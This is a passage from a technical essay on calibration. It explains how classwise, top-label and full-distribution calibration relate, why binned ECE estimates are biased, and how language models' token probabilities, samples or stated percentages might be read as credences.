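| (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Every class is calibrated. Cat, for example, gets a probability of 0.4 in the first two rows, and it occurs 50 percent of the time in the first and 30 percent in the second, or 40 percent overall. But in the first row the probabilities for cat and dog are both too low, so their errors add up. The probability that a picture shows an animal is wrong every time.

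Gopalan and colleagues therefore propose an intermediate condition, projected smooth calibration. Among other things, it ensures that for any group of classes, the model's summed probabilities are close to those of some perfectly calibrated forecaster of whether the true class is in the group. For a fixed tolerance, the number of test cases needed to check this condition grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of classes.

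This guarantee is limited in a way that matters for credences because, as they note, the calibrated forecasters for different groups need not be consistent with one another. For example, the forecaster for "cat or dog" might give a probability that differs from the sum of those given by the forecasters for "cat" and "dog". The model's own probabilities add up, but there may be no single calibrated set of probabilities close to them.

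### Does classwise calibration cover the top answer?

Classwise calibration implies top-label calibration wherever the top score is above 1/2. If a model gives "cat" a score of 0.7, the other classes share the remaining 0.3, so "cat" must be the top answer. The pictures that get 0.7 for "cat" are therefore exactly those the model labels "cat" with a confidence of 0.7. Both kinds of calibration require that 70 percent of these pictures show a cat.

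Below 1/2 the two groups can differ. A class with a score of 0.4 is the top answer if the others get 0.3 each, but not if one of them gets 0.6. Classwise calibration pools both kinds of case, so their errors can cancel. This happens in another invented example with three equally common predictions:

| Prediction | Actual frequencies | Top answer | Top score | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
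| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | class 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | (0.3, 0.7, 0.0) | class 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) | class 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Class 1 gets a score of 0.4 in two rows and occurs 40 percent of the time across them. The other scores also match how often their classes occur, so the model has classwise calibration. In the two rows with a top score of 0.6, the top answer is right 60 percent of the time. But a top score of 0.4 occurs only in the first row, where the top answer is right half the time, so the model has neither confidence calibration nor top-label calibration.

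Researchers often overlook this. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* describes confidence calibration as the weakest notion, and Gruber and Buettner claim in a theorem that a classwise error of 0 implies a confidence error of 0. The example above contradicts this. Their proof starts from the classwise equation, which holds for each fixed class k, and replaces k with the top class. But the top class changes from case to case, so the new equation groups the cases differently. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) are more careful in *Classifier Calibration*. They present the confidence, classwise and full-distribution conditions as increasingly strong, but allow in a footnote for rare exceptions among classifiers with classwise calibration.

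How often top scores fall below 1/2 depends on the task. ResNet-50's top scores on CIFAR-10 were mostly above 0.9, so the problem can seldom arise there. Top scores below 1/2 should be more common when a model chooses among hundreds of classes.

### Averaging over many classes

Real models never have a classwise error of exactly 0, and a small one reveals less than it seems to. Gupta and Ramdas report these errors for ResNet-50 before any recalibration (the middle row multiplies the first by the number of classes):

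| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Classwise error | 0.0046 | 0.0022 |
| Classwise error × number of classes | 0.046 | 0.22 |
| Top-label error | 0.025 | 0.118 |

The network's top-label error is almost five times as large with 100 classes as with ten, even though its classwise error (first row) is smaller. The other three networks show the same pattern, with classwise errors between 0.0019 and 0.0024 on CIFAR-100.

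The classwise error shrinks as the number of classes grows because it is an average over classes. A picture of a tiger gets a probability near 0 for rocket, tulip and dozens of other classes. These probabilities are nearly all correct, and each class counts as much as "tiger" does. The worst possible model puts all its probability on a class that never occurs, while another class always occurs. With L classes, two then have a gap of 1 and the others a gap of 0, so the classwise error is 2/L. This maximum is 0.2 with ten classes and 0.02 with 100. ResNet-50's error is about 2 percent of the maximum on CIFAR-10 and 11 percent of it on CIFAR-100.

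Averaging over classes also makes the classwise error a weaker check on the top answer. For top scores above 1/2, every top-label gap is also a classwise gap, but the classwise error divides the sum of the gaps by the number of classes, L. So even if all top scores are above 1/2, the top-label error can be as large as L times the classwise error. With 100 classes, a classwise error of 0.0022 is compatible with a top-label error of 0.22.

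Gruber and Buettner add up the gaps of all classes without dividing by L, which avoids the dilution. Kull and colleagues divide by L, as do Gupta and Ramdas, so classwise errors from different papers can differ by a factor of L for the same model. Kull and colleagues also define a separate error for each class, which is more useful to someone who cares about one particular class.

### Recalibrating one class at a time

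One way to improve classwise calibration is to treat each class as a separate yes-or-no problem. Gupta and Ramdas recalibrate each class with the binning method they used for top-label calibration, but they use every held-out picture for every class.

The new numbers may not add up to 1. A picture could get 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.3 for toad, which add up to 1.2. If every class is calibrated, each class's scores average to its frequency, so the sum is 1 on average, but it can be above or below 1 for any one picture. The usual remedy is to renormalise by dividing each number by the sum, but Kull and colleagues warn that the result is not guaranteed to be calibrated.

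Renormalising calibrated scores can make them miscalibrated. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a calibrated score of 0.6 for two equally common kinds of picture, and its scores for the three classes add up to 1.2 for one kind and 0.8 for the other. Renormalising changes the 0.6 to 0.5 for the first kind and 0.75 for the second. If both new scores were right, 62.5 percent of these pictures would show cats, but only 60 percent do. So at least one of the new scores is wrong, unless other pictures with the same new score happen to offset the error.

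Gupta and Ramdas call the size of renormalisation's effect on classwise error one of their most striking findings. Recalibrating each class lowered ResNet-50's classwise error on CIFAR-10 from 0.0046 to 0.0028, but with renormalisation the error rose to 0.0050, which is worse than with no recalibration. Across four networks and two datasets, recalibration without renormalisation gave the lower classwise error in all eight combinations. In five of them, the renormalised version did worse than the original network.

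But the renormalised version had the lowest top-label error of all the methods they compared, again in all eight combinations. So the better method depends on which condition matters.

Without renormalisation, the numbers for the classes may not add up to 1. If they add up to 1.2, for example, they are incoherent as credences, even if each class is perfectly calibrated.

### Calibration lenses

All these conditions check some aspect of the model's prediction. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* introduces a general method for doing this, the calibration lens. A lens replaces the original outcome with a simpler one, such as whether the top answer is right, and computes the new outcome's probability from the model's vector. Researchers then group the cases by these probabilities and compare them with how often the new outcome occurs in each group.

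Widmann and colleagues give the example of a model that grades tumours from 1 to 4. A prediction of (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) makes grade 3 or 4 twice as likely as (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) does, which bears on whether to choose an aggressive therapy. A check on the top answer treats the two predictions alike, but a lens that merges grades 3 and 4 separates them. Here are several lenses applied to the first of these predictions:

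| What the lens records | Computed probabilities | Condition it tests |
|---|---|---|
| the exact grade | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | full-distribution calibration |
| grade 1 or 2, or grade 3 or 4 | 0.6, 0.4 | calibration for these two groups |
| whether the top answer is right | 0.5, 0.5 | confidence calibration |
| the top answer and whether it is right | 0.5, 0.5, for "grade 1" only | top-label calibration |
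| whether the top answer, the second answer or neither is right | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | calibration of the two highest scores |
| grade 3 or not | 0.1, 0.9 | calibration of class 3 |

Classwise calibration needs one lens of the last kind for each class. Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado note in *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (2022) that no single lens produces the classwise error.

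A model with full-distribution calibration passes every lens, so failing any one lens proves that a model lacks full calibration. Passing is weaker evidence, since the model with six predictions passes every lens that merges classes, and the lenses for the highest score and the two highest scores, but is still wrong about every vector it predicts.

Lenses are most useful when there are too many classes to check whole vectors. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* sorts the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into three groups, which reduces each prediction to three numbers that can be plotted in a triangle. For LeNet, a small, old network, the deviations from calibration were small, especially for its most frequent predictions. This supports LeNet's probabilities for the three groups, but doesn't test how it divides each group's probability among the classes in it.

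### Which condition implies which

With two classes, top-label, classwise and full-distribution calibration are equivalent, because one class's probability determines the other's. Confidence calibration is not equivalent to these, although *Evaluating model calibration in classification* and Silva Filho and colleagues count it as such. The forecaster who overstated the chance of rain by 10 points every day still had perfect confidence calibration.

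With three or more classes, the implications are as follows:

| A model with … | has confidence calibration? | has top-label calibration? | has classwise calibration? | has full-distribution calibration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| confidence calibration | yes | no | no | no |
| top-label calibration | yes | yes | no | no |
| classwise calibration | only for top scores above 1/2 | only for top scores above 1/2 | yes | no |
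| full-distribution calibration | yes | yes | yes | yes |

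## Why estimates of calibration error are biased

All these conditions concern frequencies in a whole population, but researchers have only a test set, so they must estimate the calibration error. The usual estimate, the binned ECE, can be too low, because putting different scores in one bin can hide miscalibration. It can also be too high, because a calibrated model can look miscalibrated when a bin has few answers. Papers often mention only one of these biases. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, describe the binned ECE as biased upwards, whereas Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, note that a fixed set of bins gives a lower bound on the error.

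### How bins hide errors

Suppose a model gives half of its answers a score of 0.6 and the other half 0.8, and is right 70 percent of the time in both halves. Every score is off by 0.1, so the true calibration error is 0.1. But if both scores fall in the same bin, the average score and the accuracy are both 0.7, so the binned ECE is 0. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives an example with a larger error, in which events that happen half the time get scores of 1/4 and 3/4. The true error is 1/4, but the binned ECE is again 0 if there is only one bin.

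More data would not help, since the gap in the bin would still be 0 with a million answers. With unlimited data and fixed bins, the binned error never exceeds the true error, for the same reason that the confidence error never exceeds the top-label error.

Narrower bins hide less calibration error, provided that accuracy changes gradually with the score. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) proves that B bins of equal width hide an error of at most (1 + L)/B, where L is the fastest rate at which accuracy changes as the score rises. If L is 1, ten bins hide an error of at most 0.2, and 100 bins hide at most 0.02.

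### How small samples create errors

Narrower bins also contain fewer answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers a score of 0.7. On average 70 of them are right, but in a particular test set the number might be 66 or 75. The binned ECE counts either result as an error, because it takes the absolute difference between accuracy and score.

The average size of this spurious gap is easy to work out. If each of n answers has a chance p of being right, the share of right answers has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a roughly normal distribution, the average absolute deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. The expected gap is therefore about

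√(2p(1 − p)/(πn)),

which is 0.037 for p = 0.7 and n = 100. Halving it takes four times as many answers.

Both biases appear if we compare the first model above with a perfectly calibrated one, which is right 60 percent of the time at 0.6 and 80 percent of the time at 0.8. Suppose the test set contains 100 answers with each score:

| Model | True error | Expected estimate with one bin | Expected estimate with two bins |
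|---|---|---|---|
| right 70% of the time at both scores | 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.100 |
| perfectly calibrated | 0 | 0.025 | 0.036 |

With one bin, the estimated calibration error is almost the same for both models. With two bins, the estimate is correct for the first model, but the calibrated model appears to be off by nearly 4 percentage points.

Futami and Fujisawa call the two effects binning bias and statistical bias, and conclude that the expected value of the binned ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true error. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) writes the total bias of a related estimator as a sum in which cancellation within bins has a minus sign, which makes the opposition between the two effects explicit.

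The number of bins is thus a compromise. For bins of equal width, Futami and Fujisawa prove that the expected difference between the estimate and the true error is at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2/n).

The first term falls as the number of bins grows, and the second rises. The number of bins that minimizes the bound grows in proportion to the cube root of the number of test cases. The minimized bound shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes eight times as much data. With 10,000 test cases and L = 1, the best choice is about 49 bins, which gives a bound of about 0.12. The actual difference is usually much smaller, but the theorem guarantees only the bound. For the squared version of the error, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) similarly finds that the statistical bias becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases.

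### Simulating a perfectly calibrated model

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a model whose true calibration error was 0. They fitted a smooth distribution to the confidence scores of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and drew 200 scores from it. They generated right and wrong answers at random, so that an answer with a score of 0.9 had a 90 percent chance of being right. They computed the binned error with 15 equal-width bins, the most popular setting, and repeated the procedure a million times. The estimates were systematically well above 0.

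Larger test sets reduce this bias but don't remove it. With 5,000 cases, the estimate for a perfectly calibrated model could still be off by 2 percentage points. With 200 cases, an estimate of 12 percent could mean a true error of 5 or 8 percent, depending on how the scores were distributed. Roelofs and colleagues square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight than the ordinary ECE does.

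The formula for a single bin gives comparable figures for the ordinary ECE. Here is roughly what to expect from a perfectly calibrated model whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 15 bins:

| Test cases | Expected binned ECE |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.086 |
| 1,000 | 0.038 |
| 5,000 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 |

Networks whose scores are mostly close to 1 have lower values, because p(1 − p) is small there.

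Roelofs and colleagues also measured how many cases a test needs to detect miscalibration if it may wrongly flag at most 5 percent of calibrated models. Detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, the test could reliably detect only errors above 10 points.

### When tiny changes in the scores matter

Even with unlimited data, a tiny change in a model's forecasts can greatly change its true calibration error. In the earlier example of two weather stations, it rains on half the days on the coast and a tenth of the days inland. If the test days come equally from both stations, a model that always forecasts 30 percent is perfectly calibrated. Suppose it instead forecasts 30.1 percent on the coast and 29.9 percent inland. The difference is too small to affect anyone's plans, but each forecast now belongs to one station. It rains after 50 percent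 of the 30.1 percent forecasts and 10 percent of the 29.9 percent forecasts, so the true calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.199.

Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, discuss the extreme case, in which one kind of input is always positive and the other always negative. A model that gives both a score of 0.5 has a calibration error of 0, but if it gives the positive kind 0.501 and the negative kind 0.499, the error is 0.499. For these two scores, the binned ECE depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. An even number puts a boundary at 0.5, which separates the scores and gives an estimate of about 0.5. An odd number puts both scores in the middle bin and gives an estimate of about 0. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that such jumps are possible exactly when errors for different inputs with the same score partly cancel, as they do for the two stations.

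One response is to smooth the error by adding a little random noise to the model's raw scores before comparing them with the outcomes, which mixes cases with similar scores. The forecasts of 30.1 and 29.9 percent become nearly indistinguishable, and the error stays close to 0. The smoothed error provably has no jumps, but its value depends on how much noise the researcher adds.

Chidambaram and colleagues adapted the extreme case from Błasiok and colleagues, who instead measure how far a model is from the nearest perfectly calibrated one. The model with the two slightly different forecasts is at most 0.001 away, because changing each forecast by that much makes it calibrated. This measure seems more sensible for attributing credences, since it is hard to see why it would matter whether someone's credence is 0.299 or 0.301.

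The jumps may be rare in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and several more on ImageNet, a much larger collection of pictures. When they varied the number of bins between 1 and 100, the binned ECE hardly changed and stayed close to the smoothed error. One likely reason is that these networks err mostly in one direction, so few of their errors cancel out. The binned ECE may be less stable for models that use only a few different scores, because many inputs then share a score.

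### Why every estimate needs an assumption

A more basic limit is that most classifiers rarely produce exactly the same score twice. Suppose a model gives thousands of answers scores close to 0.7, all different, and 70 percent of the answers are right. If each answer had a 70 percent chance of being right, the model is calibrated. But perhaps 70 percent of the exact scores always go with right answers and the others always go with wrong ones, in a pattern too fine to notice. The true calibration error would then be 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. We cannot tell which is the case from a test set in which no score repeats.

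Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, study confidence intervals for how often the event happens at each score, and require the intervals to be valid for any population. They prove that if the scores can take every value in some range, such intervals cannot shrink to zero width, however much data there is. The intervals can shrink to zero width if the model uses only a limited number of scores, or if researchers first sort the scores into bins.

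Estimating the true calibration error of continuous scores relies on an assumption, usually that answers with similar scores are right about equally often. This is plausible for most models. Rounding the scores avoids the assumption, but the resulting estimate applies only to the rounded scores.

### Estimating the error of whole vectors

Checking full-distribution calibration requires grouping cases by the whole vector of probabilities, and the number of possible vectors grows very quickly. Suppose we round every probability to a multiple of 0.1. With L classes, the number of vectors is the number of ways to divide ten tenths among them:

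| Classes | Possible vectors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 66 |
| 4 | 286 |
| 10 | 92,378 |
| 100 | about 43 trillion |

A researcher would need 28,600 test cases to have 100 for every vector on the grid with four classes, and more than 9 million with ten. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 pictures. A real network's outputs cover a small part of the grid, because the network usually gives one class nearly all the probability. Vectors that spread probability over several classes are therefore rare, but they are the ones for which full-distribution calibration adds most to a check on the top answer. The grid is also too coarse to distinguish a 1 percent chance of a person on the road from a 4 percent chance.

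Kernel estimators replace the bins with weights. In *A Consistent and Differentiable L_p Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022) estimate, for each test case, how often each class occurs when the model predicts that case's vector. They average the true classes of all the other cases, giving more weight to those with similar predicted vectors. The estimated error is the average distance between these frequencies and the predicted vectors. They prove that this estimate approaches the true error as the test set grows, provided the model's predictions are distributed smoothly enough. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues extended the method to a wider family of errors, with a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

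These proofs describe what happens as the test set grows very large, and results on test sets of ordinary size can be very different. Berta and colleagues tried the 2022 estimator on 168 classifiers with 3 to 26 classes. It overestimated the error in nearly all trials, and its typical estimate was more than twice the true value.

Kernel tests, such as the one by Widmann and colleagues, avoid estimating the frequencies. They search for a function of the predicted vector that correlates with the model's errors. If the model is calibrated, no such function exists, because the errors average to zero for every predicted vector. The search is manageable even with many classes, and its result can provide evidence of miscalibration. But Berta and colleagues point out that this result is a different quantity from the calibration error, which is an average gap between probabilities and frequencies.

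### Better bins and corrections

Roelofs and colleagues found that estimates of calibration error for the top answer alone are consistently less biased when bins contain equal numbers of cases than when they have equal width. Most scores on CIFAR-10 are close to 1, so with equal-width bins, each of the lower bins contains only a few cases.

They also propose choosing the number of bins by starting with two and adding one at a time, stopping just before the accuracy in some bin falls below that in the bin before it. The rule assumes that true accuracy never falls as the score rises, as Dimitriadis and colleagues do for rain forecasts, so it treats any dip in measured accuracy as a sign that the bins have become too small.

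Debiasing instead subtracts the amount that chance adds on average. This works for squared gaps, where the correction for a bin with n answers and accuracy a is a(1 − a)/(n − 1). Suppose 75 of 100 answers with a score of 0.7 are right. The squared gap is 0.0025 and the correction is 0.0019, which leaves 0.0006, so the estimated gap is about 0.025 instead of 0.05. The correction does not account for errors that cancel within a bin.

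Roelofs and colleagues compared the methods in simulations based on ten trained networks. The average size of the bias was about a third smaller with their rule than with debiasing, but debiasing did better for perfectly calibrated models. Both did better than the usual method. They also used the estimates to choose among three ways of recalibrating each network. They made the best choice for seven of the ten networks with their rule and for three with the usual binned ECE. The simulations favour their rule somewhat, because accuracy rose with the score in all the simulated models, as the rule assumes.

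### A lower bound from recalibration

Berta and colleagues measure a model's calibration error by the most that recalibration could reduce its loss. For example, a model that always gives a score of 0.8 and is right 70 percent of the time has an average squared loss of 0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.22. Replacing the 0.8 with 0.7 lowers the loss to 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and no other score lowers it further. The improvement of 0.01 is the square of the gap between 0.8 and 0.7.

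To get the gap itself, they use a different loss, which depends on the model's original score. With this loss, the improvement from a recalibration depends only on whether it raises or lowers the score. If it lowers the score, the improvement is the average of the original score minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it raises the score, the improvement is the average of the outcome minus the original score. In the example, lowering the 0.8 gives an improvement of 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, whether the new score is 0.7 or 0.75. Raising it would give −0.1.

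For two classes, their estimator, V-ECE, works like this:

1. Divide the test set at random into five parts.
2. Use four of the parts to fit a recalibration function.
3. Apply the function to the fifth part, and compute the improvement there.
4. Repeat this with each of the other parts in the role of the fifth, and average the results.

The expected value of this estimate is at most the true calibration error. Fitting does not use the outcomes in the fifth part, so the function's improvement there equals, on average, its improvement in the whole population. The best possible function's improvement equals the true error, so a poorly fitted function can only lower the expected estimate.

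The binned ECE has no such guarantee because it uses the same outcomes to determine whether the scores in a bin are too high or too low and to measure by how much. So the measured gap can never be negative, even if it is entirely due to chance. If the second step used new outcomes, a calibrated model's gaps would be negative as often as positive and would average 0.

The guarantee applies only to the average over many test sets, so a single estimate can still be too high. It can also be negative, and Berta and colleagues then replace it with 0. This brings the estimate closer to the true error, but the average estimate can then exceed the true error by up to one standard deviation of the original estimate.

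To test the method, they needed classifiers with known calibration errors. They took the predictions of 344 real classifiers for tabular data and trained a separate model to estimate how often each class follows a given prediction. They then drew new outcomes at random using those estimates as the probabilities, so the true probabilities for the new data were known. The test sets contained between 915 and 10,177 cases.

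With three or more classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators. With two classes, it was among the most accurate of 17, although the paper's text and appendix are inconsistent on whether it beat debiasing for squared errors. Its typical estimate was 84 percent of the true absolute error with two classes and about 70 percent with more. For squared errors, its typical estimate was less than half the true value. The absolute error is relatively easy to estimate because only the direction of the recalibration matters. That direction is easy to find when a score is far off, and getting it wrong has little effect on the estimate when the score is nearly right.

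The usual binned ECE was too high in 88 percent of the trials with two classes, typically by a third. But it was better than V-ECE at ranking the eight models for each dataset by their absolute errors. If all the estimates are too high by similar amounts, their order is still right. So a binned ECE can be a reasonable way to compare models on the same test set even when its value is misleading.

Berta and colleagues caution that other kinds of model and data may have different patterns of miscalibration. They did not test language models.

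### Why no estimator is unbiased

V-ECE replaces an upward bias with a downward one. Berta and colleagues show that no unbiased estimator of calibration error exists, even in the simplest case. Suppose a model gives every input a score of 1/2, and let θ be the true frequency of the event. The calibration error is then |θ − 1/2|, and its graph is a V with its point at θ = 1/2.

Now suppose the test set has n cases. The only useful information in it is the number of cases j in which the event happened, so an estimator amounts to a list of numbers t_j, one for each possible j. Its expected value is

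Σ_j t_j × (n choose j) × θ^j × (1 − θ)^(n − j).

With one case, this is t_0(1 − θ) + t_1θ, a straight line. With two cases, it is at most a parabola, and with n cases it is a polynomial of degree n or less. The graph of a polynomial has no sharp points, so it cannot match the V for every θ, although more cases allow a closer match.

The squared error, (θ − 1/2)², is a parabola in θ, so it has an unbiased estimator once there are two cases. This is why debiasing uses squared gaps. With exactly two cases, the estimator must be 1/4 if the outcomes agree and −1/4 if they differ. It is right on average only because it is sometimes negative, even though a squared error cannot be.

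### Reading a high or a low estimate

Suppose a model's estimated ECE is 0.04, using 15 bins and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 1,000 test cases, this is no evidence of miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated model would have an average estimated ECE of 0.038. With 10,000 cases, that average would be 0.012, so 0.04 is strong evidence of miscalibration.

An estimate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of test cases and the value expected from a calibrated model. Researchers can find that value by simulating outcomes from the model's own scores, as Kull and colleagues did for their network.

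An error bar is also useful, but it cannot replace this baseline. Roelofs and colleagues note that resampling the test set measures how much an estimate varies, but not its bias. For the calibrated model with 1,000 cases, the binned ECE has an average of 0.038 and a standard deviation of about 0.008. An interval of two standard deviations on either side of the average would run from about 0.02 to 0.05, which excludes the true error of 0.

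If the estimate is clearly above the baseline, the model is miscalibrated for the population the test cases came from. The true error is probably at least the estimate minus the baseline (0.028 in the example with 10,000 cases), because binning can only hide errors.

A low estimate is weaker evidence, because a test with 500 cases could easily have missed an error of several percentage points. It also depends on the assumption that answers with similar scores are right about equally often. V-ECE is also a lower bound, so the true error may be larger even when V-ECE is close to 0.

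Someone who attributes credences to a model because its numbers match the frequencies has to rely on a low estimate of calibration error, so they should also say how large an error the test could have missed.

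## Which probability of a language model is being calibrated

All the conditions so far can be applied only if we know which probabilities to check. For a language model, those probabilities depend on the readout researchers choose, and the same model can be well calibrated on one readout and badly calibrated on another.

### Three readouts and their assumptions

Keeling and Street sort the readouts in use into three groups. Here they are applied to the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*:

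| Readout | What the researcher does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| stated percentage | asks the model how confident it is that Fincher directed the film | the model writes "75%" |
| agreement among samples | asks 100 times who directed the film | 95 answers name Fincher, which gives 0.95 |
| token probability | asks "True or false?" and looks up the probability of "True" | 0.75 |

A stated percentage is useful only if it depends on how confident the model is. It could instead reflect which percentages people tend to write in similar sentences. The model also samples the number at random, so it might write 75% now and 90% a minute later. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report cannot directly reveal a credence, but they think many reports might if, for example, nearly all of them fell between 93% and 97%.

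Agreement among samples measures confidence only if doubt makes the answers vary, and a person who is 60 percent sure that Fincher directed the film may well answer "Fincher" every time. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Someone who always predicts heads is right 60 percent of the time, whereas someone who predicts heads at random on 60 percent of tosses is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time. A model trained to give correct answers should therefore put nearly all its probability on its best guess, even if that guess is often wrong. Wagner and Abend argue that calling this overconfidence is a category error.

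Token probabilities face the same objection, and they also depend on what people choose to write. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

They recommend stated percentages, because a model that aims to be accurate should report 60 percent for the coin. They concede that stated percentages are often poorly calibrated, but think better training can fix this. Their argument shows that a stated percentage at least answers the right question, but not that it expresses a credence, since a model could learn to write good percentages as a separate skill that doesn't affect its other answers.

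### Three bridge principles

Keeling and Street examine three principles that would turn token probabilities into credences. Suppose a model has to answer "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and gives these (invented) probabilities to the first token:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 |
| "yes", "Sure" or "Absolutely" | 0.15 |
| "No" or "no" | 0.20 |
| "Probably" or "Perhaps" | 0.06 |
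| anything else | 0.04 |

According to the simple bridge principle, the model's credence is the probability of "Yes", which is 0.55. But "Sure" affirms the proposition just as well, so there is no reason to count only one of these tokens.

The additive principle adds the probabilities of all tokens that mean yes, which gives a credence of 0.70 that Fincher directed the film. By the same method, the credence that he did not is 0.20. The two add up to only 0.90 because the model also gives some probability to tokens that neither affirm nor deny the proposition, such as Keeling and Street's examples "triangle" and "Basingstoke".

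The normalised principle excludes such tokens and divides the probability of yes by the total for yes and no, which gives 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, do something similar with multiple-choice questions. They add up the probabilities of variants such as "A", "A." and "a", and for some measures they rescale the options' totals to sum to 1.

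Keeling and Street object that this also discards "Probably", which does express an attitude to the proposition. Including it is difficult because it requires combining two scales, the probability that the model gives to the word and the degree of confidence that the word expresses.

In this example the difficulty has little effect on the number. If we count all of the 0.06 as denial, the result is 0.70/0.96, or 0.73, and if we count it as affirmation, 0.76/0.96, or 0.79. That difference is acceptable to a researcher measuring calibration, as long as the model rarely hedges. But a principle for attributing credences to the model has to work for hedged answers too.

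Keeling and Street's other objection applies to all three principles. A model can give different probabilities when the same question is reworded, for example as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" The probability of hedging words doesn't limit how large this difference can be. Researchers could average over several wordings, but Keeling and Street reply that this would need its own justification.

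### Temperature and sampling

The user's settings also affect token probabilities and samples. The network computes a raw score x_k for each token k, and the program converts the scores into probabilities using a number T, the temperature:

p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ_i e^(x_i/T).

Dividing the scores by T is the same operation as temperature scaling in classifiers. A low temperature favours the likeliest token, and a high one evens out the probabilities. Sampling methods can also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k likeliest tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds p. Here is what happens to three one-word answers:

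| Setting | "Fincher" | "Tarantino" | "Coppola" |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| T = 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| T = 1, top-k with k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| T = 1, top-p with p = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The same network can thus name Fincher in anywhere from under half to 100 percent of samples. If the model has a credence, it presumably depends on the network and not on the user's settings. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, which is typically 1, and excluding no tokens. But they note that nobody has explained why the resulting distribution of answers should reliably reflect the model's credences.

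The settings that distort a model's probabilities least may not be the ones that calibrate them best. Lamb (2025), in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*, found that adjusting the temperature can make the confidence in an answer's meaning better calibrated. This is useful, but it is a form of recalibration. If a model's probabilities match the frequencies only at a temperature that a researcher chose for that purpose, the researcher is partly responsible for the match.

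### From tokens to meanings

A model has next-token calibration if, among the places where it gives a token a probability of 0.3, that token comes next 30 percent of the time. This is a claim about text, but it can also be a claim about answers if a single token is the whole answer, as in a multiple-choice test.

Longer answers can be worded in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give a probability of 0.3 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris", 0.2 to "The capital of France is Paris" and 0.2 to "Rome". No single wording gets more than 0.3, but the probability of an answer that means Paris is 0.8.

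Even if each of these probabilities is calibrated, their sum may not be, as with the model that was calibrated for cats and for dogs but always wrong about "cat or dog". So next-token calibration does not guarantee calibration over meanings.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether language models have it anyway. For each question, they did the following:

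1. They showed the model five example questions with answers, then the question itself, and drew 50 answers at temperature 1.
2. They reduced each answer to a short form, such as "Paris". For full sentences, they had another language model do this.
3. For questions outside mathematics, they also asked that other model which answers agreed, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" ended up in the same group.
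4. They took the largest group's share of the 50 answers as the model's confidence, and checked whether that group's answer was right.

If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7. They therefore tested confidence calibration, but with a new set of classes for every question. Wagner and Abend point out that it can be unclear how to group the answers, for example whether "probably heads" belongs in the same group as "heads".

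### Why training on text might calibrate meanings

Nobody trains a language model to match its probabilities for the meanings of its answers to the frequencies of those meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that it learns to do so because a mismatch would make it worse at predicting text.

Suppose that, for a certain group of questions, a model gives a total probability of 0.7 to all the ways of expressing its favourite answer, but that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. The model could then multiply the probability of each of these phrasings by 6/7, and that of every other answer by 4/3. This would change the totals from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4. The standard training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct text. On average, the change would reduce it by

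0.6 × ln(6/7) + 0.4 × ln(4/3) ≈ 0.023.

If training has already found all the easy improvements, no such improvement is left, and the model must be calibrated.

The argument has three steps, with different degrees of support:

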